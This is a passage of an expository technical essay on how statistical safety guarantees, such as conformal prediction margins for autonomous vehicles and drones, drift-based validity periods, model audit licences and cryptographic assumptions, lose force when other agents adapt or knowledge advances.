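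None of these programs had a formal guarantee, so no theorem failed. They had only a record against known opponents, which was weak evidence of how they would do against an opponent that learned specifically to beat them. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar result in *Legends of Code and Magic*, a card game for testing AI programs. Its agents were closely matched when they played each other but 28 points apart against a program that learned a best response to each. There was only one such run per agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

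Go does permit guarantees about individual positions. Its life-and-death problems ask whether a group of stones can survive, and a computer can sometimes solve one exactly by finding a good answer to every possible reply. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines 83 problems solved this way and refers to the attacks on KataGo to explain why exact solutions are useful. No future opponent can learn to refute such a solution, because it already contains a reply to each of the opponent's moves. However, a program that relies on the solution still has to reach that position safely.

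## How does a guarantee fail when others respond to the system it covers?

If engineers measure how far people stray from a car's predictions, they can give the car a smaller safety margin than the worst case requires. The margin then depends on data about people's behaviour, and that behaviour may change in response to the margin.

### A margin from past errors

Conformal prediction turns past prediction errors into such a margin. The simplest version, *split conformal prediction*, uses calibration data that played no part in training the predictor. Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will be at each moment of the next five seconds, and its engineers have records of $N$ past crossings. They give each crossing a *score*, the largest distance between the predicted position $\hat{y}_t$ and the actual position $y_t$:

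$$s = \max_t \|\hat{y}_t - y_t\|.$$

They sort the scores from smallest to largest. The margin $q$ is the $k$th score, where $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, $\alpha$ is the failure rate they will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 crossings and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 901st score. With the same $\alpha$ and fewer than nine crossings, $k$ would be larger than $N$, so there would be no finite margin.

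The guarantee concerns *coverage*, the probability that the next score is no larger than the margin:

$$P(s_{\text{new}} \le q) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The proof requires only that the old scores and the new one be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. When all $N+1$ scores are sorted together, the new one is therefore equally likely to take any place. If it takes one of the first $k$ places, it is no larger than $q$. The new score is thus no larger than $q$ with probability $k/(N+1)$, or possibly more if there are ties, and $k$ was chosen to make $k/(N+1)$ at least $1-\alpha$.

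This holds regardless of how people walk or how good the predictor is. A poor predictor produces larger scores and therefore a larger margin $q$. The car then plans a route that stays at least $d + q$ from the person's predicted position at every moment, where $d$ is the smallest safe distance. As long as the person stays within $q$ of the prediction, the car stays at least $d$ from the person.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, but a fleet usually relies on one set for many later crossings. To guard against an unlucky set, engineers can use a larger score as the margin. If the crossings are independent and the risk $\delta$ of a misleading set should be at most 5%, they can replace $\alpha$ with $\alpha - \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$. For 1,000 crossings, the new value is 0.061 and the margin becomes the 939th score.

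Neither version holds if people's habits change. If pedestrians start to step out further in June, a June crossing is more likely to rank near the top of a list from March, so the step in the proof that treats every place on the list as equally likely is false.

### How the margin changes the data behind it

Engineers set the margin from errors measured as people crossed in front of a car that was using an earlier margin. When the car adopts the new margin, it drives differently and people respond to the new driving, so the old errors no longer apply. Engineers can measure again, but that produces another margin, which changes the driving again.

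Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an *endogenous distribution shift*, because the system's own controller causes it. An icy winter would be exogenous drift, since the car didn't cause it. Binny and Dixit build on *performative prediction*, a method Juan Perdomo and three colleagues developed in 2020 to study how predictive models influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a navigation app can fill a side street by reporting that it is empty.

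In a made-up example of how this can go wrong, people stray further from their predicted path the closer the car comes. If the car keeps a margin of $r$ metres, 90% of people stay within $1.2 - 0.3r$ metres of the prediction. The car starts with a cautious margin of 3 m. Each episode is long enough to measure this 90% distance accurately, and the car then uses the measured distance as its margin for the next episode.

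| Episode | Margin in use | Margin needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 m | 0.30 m |
| 1 | 0.30 m | 1.11 m |
| 2 | 1.11 m | 0.87 m |
| 3 | 0.87 m | 0.94 m |
| 4 | 0.94 m | 0.92 m |

In episode 1, the car's margin is less than a third of what it needs. The margin was based on an accurate measurement, but of people walking near a car that kept well away from them. Repeating the measurement works eventually, and the margin settles at about 0.92 m, because people respond by only 0.3 m to each metre of change. If they responded by more than a metre, the margin would swing further each time. Even when the margin eventually settles, people cross in front of the car during episodes 1 and 3.

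### Allowing for the response in advance

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) avoids these unsafe episodes by adding an allowance to each measured margin. The allowance covers the most that people could change their paths in response to the car's next plan.

They describe the pedestrian's movement as

$$y_{t+1} = f_Y(y_t, x_t, u_t, \nu_t),$$

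where $x_t$ is the car's state, $u_t$ its control input (such as acceleration) and $\nu_t$ the random variation in the person's intentions. The car doesn't know the rule $f_Y$. The method assumes that the rule stays the same and that a small change in its inputs causes only a proportionally small change in its output. The car's own motion must be smooth in the same way.

From this they derive a sensitivity bound. A plan $\pi$ is a sequence of control inputs over $T$ steps. If the car replaces $\pi$ by $\pi'$, and the person's random variation is the same, then

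$$\max_t \|y_t(\pi') - y_t(\pi)\| \le \beta_T \|\pi' - \pi\|,$$

where $\|\pi' - \pi\|$ is the largest change in any one input and $\beta_T$ is a constant. A score is a distance from a fixed prediction, so it cannot rise by more than the person's path moves. If $q_j$ is the margin measured in episode $j$, then the radius for the next episode is large enough when

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \beta_T \|\pi_{j+1} - \pi_j\|.$$

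This is still circular, because the new plan depends on the new radius. One way out is to search numerically for the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality. A cheaper way is to assume that changing the radius by one metre changes the plan by at most some constant $L_U$. With the *gain* $\kappa = \beta_T L_U$, the requirement becomes

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\, |r_{j+1} - r_j|.$$

The gain is the most that people's paths can move for each metre of change in the radius. If the measured margin is no larger than the current radius, the radius can shrink. The absolute value is then $r_j - r_{j+1}$, and collecting terms gives the smallest safe radius. If the measured margin is larger, the same algebra with the opposite sign gives a larger radius:

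$$r_{j+1} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j \le r_j \\[2ex] \dfrac{q_j - \kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j > r_j. \end{cases}$$

The second line needs a gain below 1, because otherwise each increase in the radius could provoke a response at least as large as the increase.

In the made-up example the gain is 0.3, so the formula gives $(0.30 + 0.3 \times 3)/1.3 = 0.92$ m. The car reaches the final margin in one step because people in the example respond exactly as strongly as the bound allows. It never uses a margin that is too small. If people responded less strongly, the radius would approach its final value more slowly, from above.

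The safety theorem then guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data from episode $j$, the plan for episode $j+1$ is safe in at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of runs. The theorem assumes that the planner can find a route clear of the enlarged region and that the first radius is safe. In practice, the second assumption means starting with a very large radius.

The theorem covers each episode separately, so confidence that every episode is covered falls as the car keeps updating. With $\delta = 0.05$, the probability that none of 20 calibration sets was misleading could be as low as $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Setting $\delta$ to 0.0025 in each episode gives 95% confidence in all 20. With 1,000 runs per episode, this only moves the margin from the 939th score to the 955th.

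The constant $\beta_T$ is a bigger practical problem. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for it, but its value grows exponentially with the length of the plan and can be far too conservative even for moderate lengths. They suggest estimating the constants from data instead, which adds another probability of error to $\delta$.

### What happened in simulation

In the first study, a car drives past a pedestrian, who moves away faster as the car gets closer. By design, the predictor does not account for this reaction. The target coverage is 90%, and each episode has 1,000 runs.

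With the allowance, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78, and coverage stayed at the target. When the researchers recalibrated after each episode without the allowance, coverage fell to near zero in the early episodes and recovered only after the radius had settled, much as in the table above. They also tried two stale margins, one measured only in the first episode and the other on pedestrians who did not react to the car. Both led to a radius of about 0.54, and coverage again fell to near zero.

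Coverage here is the share of runs in which the pedestrian stays inside the predicted region throughout, which is very different from the share without a collision. This pedestrian always reacts by moving away from the car, so leaving the region will often mean walking to safety. The collapse in coverage shows that the stale margins had lost their guarantee, but it is weak evidence of how often the car would hit anyone. The simulated pedestrians also vary little from run to run, so a margin slightly too small for one is too small for nearly all of them. Real people vary more, so the same shortfall would probably reduce coverage less.

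In the second study, one small drone flies among five others, and a collision means that two of them come within 11.5 cm. The radius started at 8 m. The first measurement, from 200 runs, gave a margin of 1.31 m, and the gain was 0.6. The next radius was therefore

$$r_1 = \frac{1.31 + 0.6 \times 8}{1 + 0.6} = \frac{6.11}{1.6} \approx 3.82 \text{ m}.$$

This can be checked from the fall in the radius, which was 4.18 m. The other drones might therefore stray by up to $0.6 \times 4.18 = 2.51$ m more than before, and adding that to the measured margin of 1.31 m gives 3.82 m. After five updates the radius was about 1.02 m. The formula can give a radius below 1.31 m only if the measured margin also falls below 1.31 m, so the other drones must have become easier to predict as the first one flew more directly.

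No method had a collision in this study, even those with stale margins. The other drones had learned to fly in a group whose members all tried to avoid collisions, and they flew as if the newcomer would do the same, so changing its margin hardly affected how they flew. The study therefore shows that the allowance lets a drone reduce an overcautious margin without losing coverage, but it gives no evidence that the allowance prevents crashes. It also used only 100 test runs per episode, and 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3%.

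The gain $\kappa$ of 0.6 is low enough for the safety theorem but too high for a separate theorem about convergence. That theorem shows that, apart from sampling error, each episode multiplies the distance between the radius and its final value by at most $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$, if this factor is below 1. This requires a gain under one-third, a type of requirement that engineers call a small-gain condition. At 0.6 the factor is 3, so the bound would allow the distance to triple. The radius settled anyway, probably because it was shrinking. For episodes in which it shrinks, the proof gives the smaller factor $2\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, which is 0.75. If the other drones had become less predictable and forced the radius to grow, the theorem would not have guaranteed that it settled again.

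### A guarantee only after the behaviour settles

Binny and Dixit also recalibrate after each episode, but they make no allowance for how people will respond. They look for a *fixed point*, a margin that stays the same when it is recalibrated on people's response to it. In the made-up example this is 0.92 m. The guarantee applies only once the process reaches the fixed point, so it doesn't cover earlier episodes. The method moves only part of the way to each new margin to make the changes gentler.

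The proof that the process converges requires that a change in how agents move changes the measured margin by at most $L_{CP}$ times as much, and that a change in the margin changes how agents move by at most $L_{MPC}$ times as much. If $L_{CP} \cdot L_{MPC} < 1$, the process is a *contraction*, so runs from any two starting points get closer with every round and converge to the same fixed point.

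Binny and Dixit argue that $L_{CP}$ is at most 1 under mild assumptions, which seems optimistic. They measure a change in movement by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance runs have to shift to turn the old distribution into the new one. Suppose the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m, so the 90% margin is 0.90 m. If the 1% of errors between 0.89 and 0.90 m each grow by 0.02 m, the average change is only 0.0002 m, but the margin rises by 0.01 m, 50 times as much. Smaller changes of the same kind give even larger ratios. The condition can therefore hold only if people's responses never produce changes like this, which has to be checked for each application.

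The method was tested in 200 simulated runs with two and three vehicles. In the two-vehicle case only one vehicle used a margin, and in the three-vehicle case all three did. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided.

| Vehicles and target | Method | Predictions missed | Collisions | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, at most 15% missed | No margin | – | 43% | 57% |
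| | Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| | Recalibrated repeatedly | 12.35% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| | Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three, at most 10% missed | No margin | – | 35.17% | 24.5% |
| | Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.33% | 88.5% |
| | Recalibrated repeatedly | 11.03% | 1% | 87.5% |
| | Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

Calibrating once made the margin too large with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, it made the margin too small, and the predicted region missed four times as often as intended. An unmodelled response can therefore make a margin either too large or too small. Collisions stayed rare even when 40.4% of predictions missed, which is another reason to report coverage and collisions separately.

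Recalibration helped less with three vehicles than with two. Without retraining, the miss rate was still slightly above its target, and the success rate was no better than with a single calibration. The fixed point was also unstable, because the margins started changing again when Binny and Dixit let this version run for longer. There was no sign of this in the first four rounds, after which they had stopped.

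### Teams of robots

A newer method, from Cherenson and Panagou's *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), again guarantees every update and extends the allowance to teams that may include several types of robot, such as ground vehicles and drones. Each type has its own margin, but changing one margin can affect every robot's movements, so each type's allowance depends on the changes in all the margins together. The robots compute the new margins by passing messages to their neighbours, without a central computer.

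The method also fixes a weakness in the drone study, where Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues computed a 90% margin for each of the five other drones and used the largest. This gives 90% coverage for each drone, but the five 10% risks could add up to a 50% risk for the whole run. Coverage stayed above 90% in the simulations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Cherenson and Panagou instead calculate one score per mission for each type of robot. For example, if at least four of five robots must track a target accurately, the score is the fourth-smallest of their five errors. Because the mission counts as a single data point, robots on the same mission can influence one another to any extent.

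If no set of new margins satisfies all the requirements, the team returns to its original, very cautious ones. This fallback is sensible but works only if the original margins are still safe, which the method has to assume in every round.

### A guarantee about the long-run average

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a different approach in 2021, *adaptive conformal inference*. It makes no assumption about how other agents respond. After each prediction, it adjusts the failure rate $\alpha_t$ that it uses to compute the next region:

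$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - m_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, $\eta$ is a small step size, and $m_t$ is 1 if the region missed and 0 if it did not. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which makes the next region larger. If $\alpha_t$ falls to zero or below, the region includes everything and cannot miss. If $\alpha_t$ rises to 1 or above, the region is empty and must miss. So $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. Adding up the updates over $n$ predictions gives

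$$\left| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t - \alpha \right| = \frac{|\alpha_1 - \alpha_{n+1}|}{\eta n} \le \frac{1+\eta}{\eta n}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, the average miss rate after 10,000 predictions is within about one percentage point of the target. This bound follows from the arithmetic of the updates, so it still holds if other agents learn, cooperate or try to mislead the system.

The method cannot control when the misses happen. Suppose the target is 10% and $\alpha_t$ starts there. An agent that does exactly what the system predicts 900 times in a row raises $\alpha_t$ to 1, and the region shrinks to nothing. The agent can then fall outside the region about 110 times in a row before the region is large enough to include everything. Over the whole period the miss rate is 11%, close to the target, but all the misses come in one stretch, and the average does not protect anyone who meets the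 car then. Cherenson and Panagou note that the same limit applies to AdaptNC, a method that adjusts the score as well as the threshold during operation. A region that includes everything also leaves a car nowhere to go, so in practice the car has to stop.

### When people learn a new response

The methods of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues and of Binny and Dixit both assume that other agents follow a fixed, possibly unknown rule, so they cover agents that react to a new margin but not agents that learn a new way of reacting. The allowance in the formula for the safe radius is $\kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|$, which is zero if the car keeps its radius the same, even though drivers who have discovered that the car always yields may treat it differently next week. The next calibration will pick up the change, but by then people will already have met a car with an outdated margin. Preventing this would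 require a bound on how fast the rule can change.

The assumption of smooth responses is doubtful too. A person at the kerb either crosses or waits, and a slight difference in the car's speed can decide which. The two paths are metres apart, so $\beta_T$ would have to be very large for such a person.

There is some evidence that riding in a driverless car changes how people act around it. *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020) compares nine people who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle with ten who had not, and reports that the riders accepted more risk when crossing in front of it, perhaps because they had come to trust it. The groups were small and the effect was modest, explaining about 5% of the variation. But a single ride changed people's behaviour without any change to the car, so recalibrating only after software changes would miss this.

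Alhuraish and colleagues list several earlier road measurements that support the same conclusion. In a field experiment, drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an autonomous vehicle, which the experimenters attributed to drivers exploiting its defensive style. Two other studies found that human drivers follow autonomous cars more closely than human-driven ones. Alhuraish and colleagues also cite Adam Millard-Ball's game-theoretic argument that if a car always yields, taking the gap is the best choice for everyone around it, whatever anyone else does. Like the cut-in data, these measurements do not show whether drivers are still learning.

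Pedestrians also have an incentive to step in front of a robot that always stops. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, describe how people learn to do this until the robot can hardly move. Their vehicle instead plays a version of the game of chicken. As it and a pedestrian approach each other, it becomes more likely to slow down, but there is always some chance that it won't. They tested it with 27 people, who each crossed its path 20 times. The vehicle moved at only 0.2 m/s, and the pedestrians had to take small steps to match.

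The pedestrians got through first in 57% of the contested moments, but this figure means little by itself because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close. A person sat in the vehicle and could cut its power at any time. In all three emergency stops, the pedestrians said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing this person and would have been less aggressive if the vehicle had lacked the safety feature. The safeguard had changed their behaviour, so data from pedestrians who did not know about it would have underestimated how close they would come.

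One possible response is to model how people adapt. In an earlier study by Sagheb and colleagues, participants adapted to a simulated car within 36 encounters. They later built a robot that keeps several models of how a person's strategy changes and updates them with experience. In tests with 11 people and a drone, and with 20 people in a driving simulator, the robot kept its influence over people better than existing methods did across more than 25 encounters. The researchers measured influence but did not provide a bound on collisions.

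## Can a validity period be calculated?

A bound on how fast other agents can change would protect people between recalibrations and let engineers calculate how long a guarantee lasts. They would divide the safety margin by the rate at which change uses it up. This calculation gave the twenty years for the car's following distance and the 200 seconds for the robot in the corridor. For a statistical guarantee, the margin and the rate are both measured in probability.

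### The basic bound

Let $P$ be the distribution of the situations in which engineers tested a system, and $Q$ the distribution of the situations it meets later. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

$$d(P, Q) = \max_E |P(E) - Q(E)|.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. As long as nobody alters the system, "the system fails" is one of these events. If its probability was at most $\alpha$ in the tests, then

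$$Q(\text{failure}) \le \alpha + d(P, Q).$$

Now let the distribution move by at most $r$ a week. After $t$ weeks the distance is at most $rt$, because the weekly distances can at most add up. A user who can tolerate a failure probability of $\beta$ can therefore rely on the guarantee for

$$t = \frac{\beta - \alpha}{r}$$

weeks. With $\alpha$ = 1%, $\beta$ = 5% and a drift of at most 0.4 percentage points a week, this is $(5-1)/0.4 = 10$ weeks.

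The bound is pessimistic, but tightening it requires knowing more about the change. After ten weeks, up to 4% of situations may be new, and the system may fail in all of them.

Justifying the 0.4 is the hard part, though a physical limit is sometimes enough. If owners replace at most 7% of the cars on a road each year, and a car's braking ability never changes after it leaves the factory, then the distribution of braking ability moves by at most 7 percentage points a year, however good the new brakes are. A margin of four percentage points then lasts about seven months. A single over-the-air update to the brake software of older cars would invalidate this argument.

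Total variation distance is also very sensitive to shifts that may hardly matter. If braking ability is normally distributed and its mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, the distance is 0.04, which uses up the whole margin.

The distance must also cover everything that happens in one use of the system. If a trip involves 20 independent encounters with other drivers, and the distribution of drivers moves by 0.4 points a week, the distribution of whole trips can move by up to 8 points a week. This reduces the calculated validity period from ten weeks to half a week.

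The calculated validity period is shortest for guarantees against very rare failures. If a car is guaranteed to cause at most one death per 100 million miles and a user would tolerate two, the margin is $10^{-8}$ deaths per mile. At 0.4 percentage points a week, the bound reaches that margin in 1.5 seconds.

A bound on ratios works better here. If no event's probability grows by more than 1% a week, a failure probability takes at least about 70 weeks to double, however small it starts. But an event with probability zero then stays at zero, so the assumption rules out anything new, such as a trick another agent has just learned.

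### Half-lives from assumed rates

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, applies the same division to calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If this error can change by at most $\lambda$ per unit of time, and the user tolerates a change of $\delta$, a test of the model expires after

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\delta}{\lambda}.$$

Wang calls this a half-life, although nothing halves. The allowance just runs down to zero at a constant rate.

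For a medical model, Wang assumes a drift of 0.01 a month and a tolerance of 0.02, which gives a validity period of two months. For a trading model, Wang assumes a drift of 0.1 a week and a tolerance of 0.01, which gives 17 hours. Wang's estimates are 15 days for autonomous driving and six months for content moderation.

These drift rates are assumed, not measured, so the figures illustrate the formula but can't be used to set an inspection schedule. The figures also describe calibration, not how often the model fails. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong 40% of the time if it assigns each of its answers a 60% probability of being correct.

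### A test with known drift

Testing how such bounds perform requires a case in which the drift is known exactly. Ma and Zhao (2026) built one in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* They study *surrogates*, machine-learning models that predict the result of an expensive experiment. For example, a chemist might use a surrogate to score 100 candidate materials and then make only the one with the highest score.

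Ma and Zhao propose that a surrogate should need a licence for this. An auditor draws 100 candidates at random, lets the surrogate choose one, and measures the true value of that choice. The auditor does this 120 times, and the 12th-lowest value becomes the licence's floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of the surrogate's future choices will fall below it. About 24 of the 120 audited choices should land in the lowest 20% of outcomes. The floor is too high only if fewer than 12 do, which happens in under 5% of audits.

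The licence covers one surrogate and one distribution of candidates. If that distribution moves by a distance $d$, any of the 100 candidates may be different, so the bound on the failure rate becomes $0.20 + 100d$. The bound reaches 100% at $d = 0.008$ and is then useless.

Ma and Zhao ran the experiment on a public collection of 15,625 neural-network designs that includes the accuracy each design reaches after training. They licensed 12 surrogates and then mixed more and more weak designs into the candidates, which let them calculate the distance exactly. In the table, a failure is a choice below the licence's floor.

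| Drift | Worst-case bound | Failures, old licence | Failures, renewed licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033 | 100% | 7–18% | 6–18% |
| 0.098 | 100% | 6–19% | 6–15% |
| 0.197 | 100% | 7–22% | 6–16% |
| 0.393 | 100% | 8–27% | 6–12% |

The worst-case bound was already useless at a drift of 0.033, but in practice no old licence exceeded its 20% ceiling until the drift was near 0.2. Renewal restored all 48 licences (12 surrogates at four levels of drift), and each renewal took another 120 measurements, as many as the original audit.

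The bound looks too cautious here because the surrogate picks the best-looking of 100 candidates, and adding weak designs that also look weak rarely changes the winner. Designs that look better than they are could change it often. If 3.3% of candidates were designs that the surrogate always ranks first and that always disappoint, then $1 - 0.967^{100}$, or about 97%, of the pools would contain at least one, and the surrogate would choose it. A supplier who had learned what the surrogate overrates could send such candidates deliberately. The figure of 0.2 is therefore evidence about one kind of accidental drift, and I wouldn't apply it to an opponent.

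Ma and Zhao recommend treating a licence as void after any drift or retraining, and earning it again, because renewal takes little effort and nobody can observe the distance outside an experiment like this one.

### Many certificates, one error budget

Renewal has a statistical price, because each certificate adds its own risk of misleading data, as each calibration set did in the pedestrian example. If the $k$th certificate is wrong with probability $\delta_k$, then

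$$P(\text{at least one of } R \text{ certificates is wrong}) \le \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_R.$$

An operator who wants 95% confidence in the whole series has to keep this sum to 0.05, so the certificates share one error budget.

*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule while training a language model. The model attempts maths problems, an automatic verifier marks the answers, and each mark leads to an update that makes similar answers more or less likely. When the verifier makes a mistake, the update goes in the wrong direction. The method accepts each proposed update, drops it or checks it with a second verifier. A certificate limits the share of accepted updates that go in the wrong direction, to 8% in the main experiments.

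Training changes the model's answers, so this evidence goes out of date. Whenever the verifier or the source of the answers changes, a new stage begins, with a new certificate and its own share of the error budget. While no acceptance rule passes the test, the method drops every push.

A smaller share of the budget requires more data, though not much more. To allow for bad luck, Hu and colleagues add a margin of

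$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3G/\delta)}{2n}}$$

to the measured result, where $G$ is the number of acceptance rules they compare and $n$ the number of test cases. With 20 rules and $\delta$ = 0.05, a margin of 0.02 takes about 8,900 cases. Dividing the same 0.05 equally among ten stages takes about 11,700 cases per stage, a third more.

The operator doesn't need to know the number of renewals in advance. The fractions $\tfrac{1}{1 \cdot 2}, \tfrac{1}{2 \cdot 3}, \tfrac{1}{3 \cdot 4}, \dots$ add up to 1, so giving the $k$th certificate a share of $0.05/(k(k+1))$ keeps the total within 0.05 however long the series runs. In the example with 20 rules, the hundredth certificate would need only about twice as much data as the first. The operator can therefore keep renewing certificates with short validity periods as long as enough new data arrive.

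Training with the certificate renewed at every refresh of the model's answers used 1.47 times the resources of ordinary training, and training with periodic renewal used 1.25 times. The model then answered 75.3% and 74.9% of test problems correctly, respectively, so the more frequent renewals added little accuracy. Keeping the original certificate for a different set of maths problems was riskier, because 10.7% of accepted pushes went the wrong way, which is over the 8% limit. Recalibrating on the new problems reduced this to 7.4%.

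Strictly, each certificate describes only the stage that supplied its evidence. Applying it to later pushes assumes they resemble the tested ones, but drift can make that assumption false even within a stage.

### Fresh evidence before the old evidence lapses

An operator can keep renewing the guarantee only if new evidence arrives before the old evidence expires. The amount of evidence needed depends on how rare the failures are.

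In the test-driving example, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure was $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the failure rate. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$. So after $n$ trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, a result known as the *rule of three*. Showing that the rate is below about 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure.

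The system has to be much safer than the limit it must meet. A system that fails on average once in 200 uses has a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the three in the formula to 4.7.

Evidence also ages while engineers are still collecting it. Suppose they collect cases for $c$ weeks, issue a certificate, and rely on it for the next $c$ weeks while they collect cases for its successor. When the successor takes over, the old cases are between $c$ and $2c$ weeks old, or $1.5c$ on average, so drift can have added up to $1.5rc$ to the failure rate. With $v$ checked cases a week and no failures among them, the bound at that moment is

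$$\frac{3}{vc} + 1.5\,rc.$$

The table gives this bound for the drift in the first example, 0.4 points a week. The user still tolerates 5%.

| Length of cycle | 50 checked cases a week | 10 checked cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 6.6% | 30.6% |
| 3 weeks | 3.8% | 11.8% |
| 6 weeks | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| 12 weeks | 7.7% | 9.7% |

With 50 cases a week, a cycle of three or six weeks is good enough. With ten a week, no cycle works, because a short one provides too few cases and a long one allows too much drift. The best result is about 8.5%, with a cycle of seven weeks. Better statistics won't help much, so the operator has to find more cases, slow the drift or accept a weaker guarantee.

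Road deaths are an extreme case. By the rule of three, a fleet that drives 5 million miles a week needs 60 weeks without a death to show a rate below one per 100 million miles. If its software changes every eight weeks, and each change restarts the count as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue it should, the count never gets past 40 million miles. No deaths over that distance would show only that the rate is below 7.5 per 100 million miles.

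Delay can also rule out renewal. Wang calculates that the medical model with a two-month half-life would need about 3,100 labelled cases a month to stay verified. A large hospital group might manage that. But if doctors learn only after a year whether a diagnosis was right, every label describes how the model performed a year ago, and adding patients doesn't change this. The trading model has the opposite problem. Its outcomes may be known within hours, but by the same formula it would need 500,000 labelled cases a week.

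Labels that a model produces itself cannot fill the gap. Wang proves that, in the worst case, no amount of unlabelled output can reveal a model's calibration error, because a well-calibrated model and a badly calibrated one can produce identical outputs. A second model that judges only those outputs has the same problem. Ma and Zhao give an example with two candidates in which the auditor counts the surrogate's predictions as measurements. The auditor certifies the wrong candidate every time, with growing confidence, without making any real measurements.

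### An opponent with no known rate of progress

All these calculations start from a rate. In cryptography, the other agent is an attacker who is trying to learn, and nobody knows a limit on how fast attackers can improve.

Security proofs in cryptography are usually conditional. A typical theorem shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. Nobody has proved that the problems behind today's public-key cryptography are hard. The evidence is that many capable people have tried and failed to solve them quickly.

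Cryptographers can calculate how long a key will withstand the part of an attacker's progress that happens at a predictable rate. Trying every key of $k$ bits takes up to $2^k$ steps. If an attacker can manage $2^{80}$ steps today, and computing power doubles every two years, a 112-bit key will withstand this attack for 64 years. Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul published recommendations based on this kind of calculation in 2001, and they also assumed that progress on problems such as factoring would continue as it had in the past. Operators also replace individual keys on a schedule, mainly to limit the damage if somebody steals one. There are also dates for migrating away from whole families of algorithms. In a 2024 draft, the US standards agency NIST proposed to stop allowing the public-key methods then in common use after 2035, because a large quantum computer could break them.

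None of these dates accounts for a new mathematical idea. If the problem behind a scheme turns out to be easy, a new key is as weak as the old one. A long record of failed attacks does not rule out such a breakthrough. If a problem has resisted attack for 50 years and breakthroughs come at a constant rate, the rule of three puts that rate below about 6% a year, which still allows a chance as high as 45% of one in the next ten years. The rate will not stay constant if attackers get better tools.

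Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improves on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the model completed the HAWK research in about 60 hours.

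On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced more serious findings. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), the statement is a strong sign that no general collapse is imminent.

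Both companies nevertheless brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems moving sooner. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed US government guidance to speed up the move everywhere.

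A security proof that rests on one of the affected problems is still correct, but the problem was already easier than people believed when they first relied on it. Measuring drift could not have revealed this, because the mathematics stayed the same while people learned more about it.

The first half of 2027 also differs in kind from the ten weeks in the first example. It is the planned date for finishing the replacement, not a calculated end of the old guarantee, since the statement gives no estimate of when an attack might become practical. Bringing the date forward still makes sense. The cryptographer Michele Mosca describes the problem with three numbers: the years $x$ for which data must stay secret, the years $y$ that migration takes, and the years $z$ until an attack is practical. If $x + y > z$, attackers who record traffic now will be able to read some of it while it still matters.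 A company can reduce $y$ even though nobody can calculate $z$. For data that must stay secret for ten years, cutting the migration from four years to six months reduces the time the old cryptography has to resist attack from 14 years to 10.5. A faster migration does not protect data that attackers have already recorded.

The new schemes also rest on unproved assumptions. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such attacks, because the world is choosing new algorithms anyway (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems at once.

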